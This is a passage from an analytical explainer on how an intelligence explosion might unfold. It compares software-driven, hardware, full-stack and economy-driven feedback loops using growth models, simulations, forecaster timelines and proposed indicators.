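Later doublings would be faster as robots became cheaper to make. In related industries, costs have usually halved after production doubled between one and five times. If the cost of robots halved after three doublings and the first doubling took a year, the fourth would take about six months. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days. Fruit flies show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but robots would also have to make equipment such as lithography machines. As Davidson and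 Hadshar acknowledge, if any essential equipment became cheaper more slowly than robots did, it could slow down the whole expansion.

### Materials, energy and permission

Raw materials look unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough solar power to raise the world's energy use 100-fold would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, while known and estimated resources are under 7 billion. That would still allow roughly a 30-fold expansion, or five doublings, before anyone had to find a substitute or mine poorer rock.

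Energy is a more immediate constraint because power stations are expensive and slow to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a lead time of one to three years for new plants, assuming no permit delays. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing all fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

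Regulation could cause longer delays. Binder replies that a state or country that refused the robots would see its neighbours build them and become rich, so eventually some government would allow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that any country that waived its permit rules would soon have most of the world's industry. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would be worldwide and permanent, but it's weaker for chips than for industry in general. The companies and skills needed to make advanced chips are concentrated in a few places, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States. A country that welcomed robots would still need machines from those places, or years to develop its own.

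*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Regulation and physical bottlenecks in production were among the main open questions it listed.

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems, because people could leave automated jobs to do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is more than four doublings, and AI might learn the remaining tasks in the meantime. The calculation assumes that workers can retrain and move, which would be hard if those tasks required great skill and were concentrated in a few chip factories.

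### Can robots do the work yet?

The least certain assumption is that AI will soon control machines as well as people do. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Binder thinks robot bodies are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The machines lacked a cheap and competent controller. If Binder is right, robotics could advance about as quickly as AI does.

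That hasn't happened yet in factories. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports how many robots factories already use, but conventional industrial robots mostly repeat motions that somebody has programmed. Humanoids could in principle take over human jobs without new equipment, but they can still find simple handling difficult. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots in Chinese garment factories that struggle to separate two pieces of fabric, because too much force distorts the material and too little fails to grip it.

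Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a small base, though the counts conflict. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body that counts more than 40,000 from China alone and says humanoids have moved into routine use at scale. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled this year, but says most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

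In Binder's model, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years of AI that can do all human cognitive work. If shipments kept quadrupling every year, they would pass ten million a year in about four years on either count. But today's growth comes from investors' money and factories that people run, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots could build one another. It could also stall if buyers found that the robots couldn't do enough useful work.

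## How would an explosion through the whole economy work?

An economy-driven explosion depends on customers paying for the work AI does in offices, shops, clinics and factories. This work raises output, and part of the gain goes into more chips, power, data and research. These lead to better AI, which can take over more kinds of work, and the next round starts from a larger economy.

An explosion through the whole economy doesn't require AI that is good at AI research. A system that only processes insurance claims still contributes, because its earnings can buy chips. But the loop needs AI that can do a large share of all jobs, and most jobs are very different from AI research.

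The money can come back to AI through developers' revenue or through investors. Revenue can rise quickly while AI is a small part of the economy, because customers shift spending from elsewhere. Once AI accounts for a large share of all spending, its budget can't grow much faster than total output. Investors can fund AI before it has earned much, and can stop if the earnings don't arrive.

### What growth theory requires

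*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of automation, after steam engines, electricity and computer chips. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. The paper distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date, which is a singularity in Ord's sense.

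If machines did every task in producing goods and services, the result would be a Type I explosion. At present, extra machines bring diminishing returns because the number of people who work with them hardly changes. If machines needed no people, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Suppose a year's output is worth half as much as the machines that made it, roughly the ratio in American manufacturing. If the economy invests 30% of its output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, it grows by 10% a year. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 25%, and further improvements raise it again.

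If machines did all the research instead, a Type II explosion could follow, but only if β is below 1. Because the equation leaves out duplicated effort, this is the same as requiring r, the returns to research, to be above 1. For technology in general, r seems to be much lower. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, report that influential estimates imply an r of about 0.3. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth theory revised in 2025, similarly conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas full automation of research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

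The effect of partial automation depends on σ, which here measures how well one task can replace another. If σ is 1, a Type II explosion can happen while people still do some of the work. If σ is below 1 and AI takes over a batch of tasks, output rises to a new level. Long-run growth doesn't change, however, under the usual assumption that ideas get harder to find.

### Combining research with investment

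In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of feedback together. The first is technological feedback between research sectors. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software, and more efficient software supplies more AI labour for chip research. The second is economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

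A simplified version with four kinds of work shows what the condition involves:

P + G · (r_G / s) + S · r_S + C · r_C > 1

P, G, S and C are the shares of tasks that AI does in production, general research, AI software research and chip research. Each r is the returns to research in that field, and s is the share of income that goes to labour. Each term is the strength of one loop, meaning the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises through that loop when AI labour rises by 1%. The general research term is divided by s because better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again.

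This version assumes that σ is 1, that the human workforce stays the same size, and that the economy always spends the same fractions of its output on chips, other machines and research. With labour's share at 0.6, an r of 0.3 for general research, and rough values for software and chips from the estimates above, the terms are:

| Where AI does the work | Loop strength if AI did all of it | Loop strength if AI did 10% |
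|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 0.10 |
| General research | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| AI software research (r of 1) | 1 | 0.10 |
| Chip research (r of 5) | 5 | 0.50 |
| All four | 7.5 | 0.75 |

If AI did 10% of the tasks in each field, the total would be 0.75 and growth would not explode. The total reaches 1 when AI does about 13% of the tasks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column that presents the economists' results, gives the same threshold.

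The threshold is low mainly because of chips. If r for chip research were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 29%, whereas raising r for software from 0.5 to 2 only lowers it from 14% to 12%. The low threshold therefore assumes that chip research will continue its exceptional record and that extra thinking can replace laboratory equipment. The second assumption is the weakest step in the case for a chip technology loop.

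Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulate a case closer to what AI companies are trying to do, in which AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. A singularity follows within six years. In the simplified version, software contributes 1 to the total and everything else about 0.3. If r for software were only 0.7, the software loop alone would fade, but the other loops would bring the total to just over 1. A little automation in other sectors could therefore make a fading software loop accelerate.

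This partly answers the question in an earlier presentation by the same economists, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025). Its first slide quotes the view that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough" to start intense feedback loops. In the simplified version, automating AI research is enough if r for software is above 1. If r is lower, the rest of the economy has to make up the difference.

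The assumption about σ matters more than any of these values. If σ is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks is not enough, whether that share is 13% or 90%. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

### The tasks that people still do

These bottlenecks are the main objection to an economy-driven explosion. In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, people want only so much of them, and spending moves to services that are hard to improve. If AI makes some work almost free, the remaining work will make up nearly all of the total cost. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

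Consider an economy in which people do all the work and produce one unit of output. Machines then take over half of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the other half. If σ is 0.5, the equations in Aghion and colleagues give these results:

| Machine labour, relative to the human workforce | Output | Share of spending on machine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 9% |
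| 100 times | 4.0 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0% |

The first tenfold increase in machine labour raises output by about 80%, and the next raises it by only 9%. By then 99% of spending goes on the tasks that people do, so making the half that machines do cheaper saves almost nothing. The loop through investment also weakens, because buying more machines no longer adds much to output. If machines could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be 100 units instead of four.

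Computers are the standard historical example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on how little they seem to have done. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links and argues that AI must take over the vast majority of them before growth accelerates.

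The example shows that getting much better at a few tasks doesn't transform an economy. It's less informative about AI that keeps learning new tasks, including deciding which matrix to invert. Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability applies here too. The cost of computing has fallen enormously, but the range of work computers can do without people has grown much more slowly.

Whether weak links prevent fast growth therefore depends on how quickly people's share of the tasks shrinks. In the example above, the ceiling on output is four because people do half of the tasks, and it quadruples each time their share halves. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises exponentially:

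| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Yearly growth of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 12% | 29% |

The first row matches the long-run growth of the American economy. In a similar simulation by Aghion and colleagues, steady automation with no other technical progress produces growth of about 2% a year. So weak links are compatible with slow growth in the past and very fast growth in the future. The higher rates also require the economy to build machines quickly enough to use the opportunity.

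Nobody has a good estimate of how fast AI will take over tasks across the economy. Tadepalli's figure for AI research, about two-thirds a year, is far above the 12% in the table, but it comes from tasks with clear scoring. AI could be much slower to take over care work, construction and jobs that the law reserves for people, and these tasks would come to dominate spending.

The economy could grow a lot before reaching even a fixed ceiling. If output rose fourfold over 20 years, it would grow by about 7% a year. That is below the 30% a year that economists usually call explosive, but it would pay for far more chips than the economy can afford now.

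### What Epoch's model predicts

Epoch AI built a model of the whole loop, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and described it in *GATE* (2025). GATE has three parts:

1. **Compute.** Spending on chips, chip research and software research increases effective compute. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, and the returns to research fall towards zero as technology approaches physical limits.
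2. **Automation.** Below a certain amount of training compute, AI takes over no tasks. Above it, each tenfold increase adds the same number of tasks until AI can do everything. The remaining compute determines how many AI workers the economy can run.
3. **Production.** AI workers, people, machines and natural resources produce the world's output. An imaginary planner divides this between consumption and investment so as to make people as well off as possible over time.

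GATE includes weak links, with a σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli reused for research tasks. Growth is still very fast. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that yearly growth in world output can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do 50–70% of them.

That result depends on AI continuing to learn new tasks. With σ at 0.61 and 30% of tasks automated, unlimited AI labour could raise the economy's effective workforce only about 2.5-fold. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in about five years. In GATE, AI takes over more tasks in the meantime because part of the output is spent on larger training runs.

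According to Epoch AI's announcement of its GATE model (2025), spending on compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. In the default simulation, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or about a quarter of world output. The optimum is this high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work sooner would justify a large upfront investment.

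Actual investment in 2025 was far below $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho offer several possible reasons, including fear of regulation, uncertainty about robots, and the difficulty of capturing the benefits of one's own research, but can't say which matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is also evidence against GATE's growth figures, which depend partly on very high investment. Potlogea and Ho call the model's default results far too aggressive and think its prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to come true.

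They therefore tried a version with three further obstacles. Developers can't capture the full benefits of research, investors don't know how much work AI will be able to do, and workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another. In this version, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around the point of full automation. This version is a better reply to the sceptics than the default run because the last obstacle makes the weak links hold back growth considerably more.

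GATE also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes growth too slow. Other simplifications make it too fast: GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, though many tasks would need robots, and that every task becomes automatable with enough compute. A software explosion can't happen in the model without economic growth of more than 1,000% a year, so GATE describes the economy-driven form almost in isolation. Epoch AI's documentation gives the equations and lets users change the assumptions, but its *Impact report 2025* still lists calibration with real-world data as work to be done. For now, GATE shows that weak links of a plausible strength don't rule out explosive growth, but it doesn't provide a forecast.

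### Will AI automate research first?

The economic loop would matter less if AI took over research long before most other work. Erdil and Barnett argue that this won't happen, and that the value of AI and the acceleration of growth will come mainly from automating ordinary jobs.

Erdil and Barnett base part of their argument on history. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Research and development, including its benefits to other companies, contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that can replace both should earn far more outside research. The larger economy could then invest more in machines and learn from experience, which they think could make growth at least ten times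 as fast as today.

Erdil and Barnett also think a researcher's whole job is harder to automate than it looks. An American survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important. AI that could handle equipment, run long projects and coordinate with colleagues could probably do most other jobs too. They expect waves of automation to disrupt work across the economy before AI transforms science, and call this process a "general automation explosion".

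A direct response, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, accepts much of this but gives reasons why AI research in particular could come early:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would be worthwhile even if the first capable systems were expensive to run.
- Research depends on the best ideas, so a system that is sometimes brilliant but often wrong could be useful. In surgery it would be dangerous.
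- Few regulations require a person to do the work.
- AI companies understand the job and have records of their own past work to use as training data.

The other reason to favour research is speed. Forethought argues that a software explosion could advance AI dramatically within months. Automating insurance claims and shop work can speed up AI only through earning money and building data centres, which takes longer.

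Under the simplified condition above, automating production strengthens the loop twice as much as automating the same share of general research, which supports Erdil and Barnett's position on general research. The two sides disagree about software and chip research, which have much higher returns and feed directly into AI. Historical figures for research as a whole are weak evidence about these fields, and medical scientists are a poor guide to the work of people whose experiments run on computers. Erdil and Barnett address software separately. They think a lack of compute for experiments would probably stop the loop early, but this depends on the value of σ in AI research, which is unresolved.

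The evidence so far supports the response on timing, because AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. But writing code is only part of research, and those companies pay for their chips with money from customers and investors who expect AI to be useful elsewhere. Research could be automated first and still depend on the wider economy. The response also argues that even if broad automation adds more to growth, automating research on AI, chips and weapons would add more to a country's power, so governments might push for that first.

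### Economists who expect modest effects

Many economists expect AI to have little effect on growth in the coming decade. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American output by less than 2% in total over ten years. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists an OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year and a European Central Bank estimate of 0.29 points. It also lists a figure of 30% for GATE.

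Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take the possibility of an explosion more seriously but still expect a slow start. They study how automation contributed to past American growth and then simulate the future. On any given task, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore contributes to growth mostly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

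Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which they describe as preliminary, give widely different results depending on the speed of automation. In one result, reported in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, in which all work improves as computer chips have, yearly growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts yearly growth of at least 30% by then, expecting AI to take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

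Coey attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. The forecasts also differ in what they leave out. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* observes that most economists who study AI omit the possibility that AI improves itself, while most work on explosive growth omits the practical constraints of running an AI laboratory. An estimate of under 2% in ten years can be right for AI that stays roughly as capable as it is now without applying to AI that learns most of the remaining tasks.

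Jones doesn't rule out an explosion. In the journal version of his essay, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through every earlier wave of automation, but calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. He expects weak links to slow that acceleration. They would not slow the dangers in the same way, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system.

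## How fast would each form be?

Estimates for an economy-driven explosion range from a few years to most of a century. Those for a software-driven explosion, if one happens at all, range from months to a few years. Four things account for most of the difference:

- how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the work
- how long the delay in each loop is
- whether the returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate
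- how far the technology can improve before it reaches physical limits

The initial jump and the delays determine how an explosion begins. After that, progress accelerates only while returns stay above the threshold, and it can accelerate for longer if the limits are further away. Davidson and colleagues add that an explosion can be sudden only if its loop has a short delay and a large gain from each pass. They think AI could take months to decades to take over the work of improving AI, which could make progress 2 to 100 times as fast.

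### The initial jump

To estimate the jump for software, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour grows 900-fold, but software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because the systems duplicate some of each other's work and have no extra compute for experiments. In their equations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5.

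Interviews with AI researchers gave similar answers, implying that software progress would become 10, 21 or 28 times as fast, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. This was sensible, because they measure the speedup from the pace of 2020–2024, and AI had already provided some of it by late 2026.

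Davidson and colleagues give no comparable figure for chip research or production. The jump there would probably take longer to appear because of manufacturing delays.

### How far there is to go

Davidson and colleagues measure the room for improvement in effective compute, which has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year.

For software, they start from the human brain, which performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, software would have to become 100,000 times as efficient just to match the brain. They think it could then improve by about seven more orders of magnitude, for a total of 12. (The paper's summary says 13.)

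Davidson and Houlden show where a figure like seven orders of magnitude might come from. The brain has far more connections than a person has experiences to train them with, so a longer education might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. People also spend only part of the day learning anything relevant to their work, and their teaching materials could be much better. Brain cells send signals slowly, and people have to coordinate through language. Multiplying the guesses for seven such factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but the researchers cut the upper figure to 10 in case some factors overlap.

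The limits for hardware are easier to estimate. According to Davidson and colleagues, chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with current technology, or by about six if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase a bit of information. Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if collectors in space captured all the sun's output.

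If three orders of magnitude still produce a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, software has room for about four more such jumps. Better chips and more chips have room for about two each. Regulation or diminishing research returns could slow progress long before it reaches any of these limits.

### Simulating a software-driven explosion

Davidson and Houlden turned these estimates into probabilities by running their model many times. Each run used random values for the initial jump, the returns to research, the loss from duplicated work and the distance to the limits, which ranged from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They held compute fixed in every run.

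They express the results in years of recent AI progress, counting gains from both software and compute. They attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains at the recent rate.

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
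| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in late 2024. In the simulations, the same amount of progress would start from AI that already matched the company's researchers.

The model's equations also show where the speed comes from. Software has recently doubled about every three months, on a measure that counts gains in capability as extra researchers. An eightfold jump shortens this to about 11 days. With everything except r, the returns to research, at its median value, the first year would go as follows:

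| r at the start | Shortest doubling time | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent in recent AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 days | 13 | Under 2 years |
| 1.2 | 10 days | 26 | Just over 3 years |
| 2 | 3 days | 41 | About 5 years |

In the middle row, which uses the paper's median r, the pace never rises more than about a sixth above its starting level. Almost all the speed comes from the initial jump, so the odds of getting three years of progress in one depend heavily on the size of that jump, which is estimated mostly from interviews. When r is 0.7, the loop fades, and by the end of the year software takes about 70 days to double, only a little faster than before AI took over. Even so, the first year brings well over a year's worth of progress.

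The 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year is harder to accept. On the measure used here, ten years of overall progress requires 80 doublings of software, but the simulations allow at most 64 before software reaches its limit. The 20% figure therefore seems to depend on a different conversion between doublings and years.

Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model hardly affected the results. Letting AI take over gradually, over five years, raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 32%, but they think this was because they also started that version with higher returns and more distant limits.

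They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its assumption of fixed compute is conservative, since companies would probably keep buying chips. It also assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it leaves out both a radical breakthrough and a sudden end to progress with current methods.

### What forecasters expect

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within a year. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it isn't directly comparable with the simulations above, which begin only once AI can do all AI research.

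The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most detailed forecasts since then. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was their most likely year, but their median dates were later. Davidson and Houlden calculate that the scenario fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and their model gives roughly a 20% chance of something faster.

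The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the whole sequence would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that coding agents had improved faster than expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

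These changes mostly concern when an explosion would start. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) also changed the forecast of how long it would last. The model now simulates the training runs that put software improvements into use, which makes a very fast explosion less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also required at least six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, to allow for steps that have to happen one after another.

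The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, they would be less than a year apart.

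Several simpler extrapolations in the November update give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they use much of the same evidence. The forecasters say that the METR estimate influenced them most, and they haven't worked out why their earlier model was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

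### The forms compared

The table below combines the room to grow with the rough odds of acceleration from Davidson and colleagues. These odds leave out regulation and conflict. "Very fast" means at least three times the pace of 2020–2024.

| Form | Longest delay in the loop | Odds that progress accelerates | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude | Likely time from start to very fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
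| Software-driven | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 | Months or less |
| AI-technology | Many months, to make the new chips | 75% | 18 | A year or more |
| Full-stack | Years, to build chip factories | 90% | 23 | Several years |
| Economy-driven | Years, to earn money and build with it | No estimate | About 23 | Several years to most of a century |

Only the time for the software-driven form is based on simulations. The times for the next two are rough inferences from the delays, and the wide range for the economy-driven form reflects economists' disagreement about weak links. The economy-driven form has as much room to grow as a full-stack explosion because it faces the same physical limits. A capability-driven explosion has no separate row because it can work through any of these loops, and its speed would depend on which one.

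The fastest form is also the least likely to accelerate. Adding a feedback loop can't lower the odds of acceleration, so the figures for the first three forms, which are based on guesses, imply roughly a 50% chance that software alone is enough, a 25% chance that acceleration also needs better chips, and a 15% chance that it needs more chip factories as well. That leaves a 10% chance that progress doesn't accelerate at all.

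### Why an explosion that needs hardware is slower

Davidson and colleagues explain that people confuse two comparisons when they expect a full-stack explosion to be at least as fast as a software-driven one just because it includes the software loop.

If r for software is 2, software nears its limits within a year in the table of simulated years, about as long as it takes to make as many chips as the world already has. Better chips would speed this up, but most of the explosion would be over before they arrived in large numbers. If r is 0.7, software progress fades over the year, and any lasting acceleration has to wait for new chips and perhaps new factories. Adding hardware speeds up progress in both cases. The second case is slower, and needs hardware to keep accelerating, because its fastest loop, the software one, is weak.

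The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of chip research and chip production, and some of its simulated explosions take more than five years. In the August update, Halstead shortened many of these long explosions because he thinks that including hardware would make them quite unlikely.

### Three possible sequences

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways the loops could follow one another, all of which they find fairly plausible.

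The gradual scenario starts at about the pace of 2020–2024. Software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate, so an explosion begins only when AI and robots can also build chip factories. Effective compute eventually doubles in months or less. This scenario requires disappointing returns to both software and chip research. Returns to chip research have been high in the past, so they would probably disappoint only if extra thinking couldn't make up for scarce laboratory equipment. Robots would also have to become good enough to do the physical work.

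In the bumpy scenario, software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude and the hardware explosions come later. This requires a large initial jump, or returns that begin above the threshold, followed by an obstacle such as a shortage of compute for experiments. The median values in Davidson and Houlden come closest to this scenario. Their 26 doublings correspond to about four orders of magnitude in training efficiency, and by the end of the year each doubling takes about a month.

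The rapid scenario, with gains of six orders of magnitude or more from software alone, requires returns that stay high and limits that are far away. AI must also shorten the delays in making chips and building factories before software progress slows. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because superhuman research would have to speed up construction and manufacturing within months.

In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues noted that few people had thought strategically about the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. The delays would give governments time to act, but in the bumpy scenario, the slowdown after the first burst could mislead them into thinking the explosion had ended.

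### Could it happen within days?

Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, allowed in 2013 for an explosion lasting days or less, even seconds. Davidson and colleagues doubt such speeds, and simple arithmetic supports their doubts.

Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher would be about six years of progress, at the recent pace, beyond AI that can automate AI research. That is a million-fold increase in effective compute, or 20 doublings. Davidson and colleagues suggest a theoretical top speed of one doubling a day, about 100 times the recent pace. Even at that speed, 20 doublings would take almost three weeks, and progress would have to accelerate a great deal to reach that speed.

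Training takes too long for most of those doublings to happen in a day. If a model needs 10²⁸ operations and the company's chips perform 10²¹ a second, as in Davidson and Houlden, training takes about four months. To finish in a day, the company would have to make training more than 100 times as efficient. That would use up about seven doublings before any further gains could go into a better model. Finding those improvements would also require experiments on the same chips.

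A company can test better prompts, tools or fine-tuning in a day, without a new training run. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected methods of this kind are each worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. Even a 30-fold increase is only about half the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so these methods could produce a burst of progress within days, but it would probably run out before reaching superintelligence.

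The best argument for a faster explosion is that training doesn't have to take months. At 10²¹ operations a second, the same chips could perform as many operations in about 17 minutes as a brain does in 30 years of learning. If AI discovered a method as efficient as human learning, training time would hardly matter. But AI would have to make training about four orders of magnitude more efficient in a single step, with few experiments along the way. If the gain came in smaller steps, each would need testing and training, and the explosion would again take months. Davidson and Houlden don't model such breakthroughs, so their results don't rule one out. Doublings that take a day or so are more plausible late in a long explosion, when training runs have already become much shorter.

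An explosion can be dangerous even if it takes years. At the constant tenfold speed-up that Ord considers, each year would bring a decade of progress. A company three months ahead of a rival would have a lead equivalent to two and a half years today, and a government that took two years to pass a law would be regulating AI 20 years more advanced than the systems it began with.

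## Which signs would tell the forms apart?

Every form of intelligence explosion would make AI improve faster, so faster progress alone would not show which form had begun. The forms differ in which quantities would depart from their trends first. Most of these quantities are already changing. At the leading AI companies, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. The last column of the table therefore lists quantities that would keep changing at about their old rate.

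| Form | What changes first | What follows | What stays near its old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-driven | The compute needed for a given score falls faster, and new models take less time to develop | The same chips do more research, and scores rise faster on many tests | Research staff, total compute, chip factories |
| Capability-driven | AI does a larger share of research tasks, including longer and harder ones | People work on fewer kinds of task, and research speeds up | The cost of tasks AI could already do |
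| AI-technology | Chip design takes less time, and performance per watt and per dollar rises faster | Total compute rises faster, about a year later | The number of chip factories |
| Full-stack | Factories and power plants take less time to build, and robot production speeds up | Chip output, electricity use and mining grow faster | The number of people in construction and manufacturing |
| Economy-driven | AI revenue and investment take a larger share of output | Output and electricity use grow faster, and real interest rates may rise | The progress that each dollar of AI research buys |

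These predictions follow from how each loop works. Nobody can check them against a past explosion, and several loops could run at once.

The main sign of a software-driven explosion is that progress speeds up more than its inputs do. If efficiency began to rise tenfold a year while staff and research compute still only tripled, something else would have to be adding to the research effort, most likely AI labour. If all three sped up together, more money could explain it. The compute figure should cover only the chips used for research, because a company could speed up its research without buying more chips by moving some from serving customers to running experiments.

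Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The time between product releases is a poor substitute, because a company can release smaller updates more often without speeding up its research.

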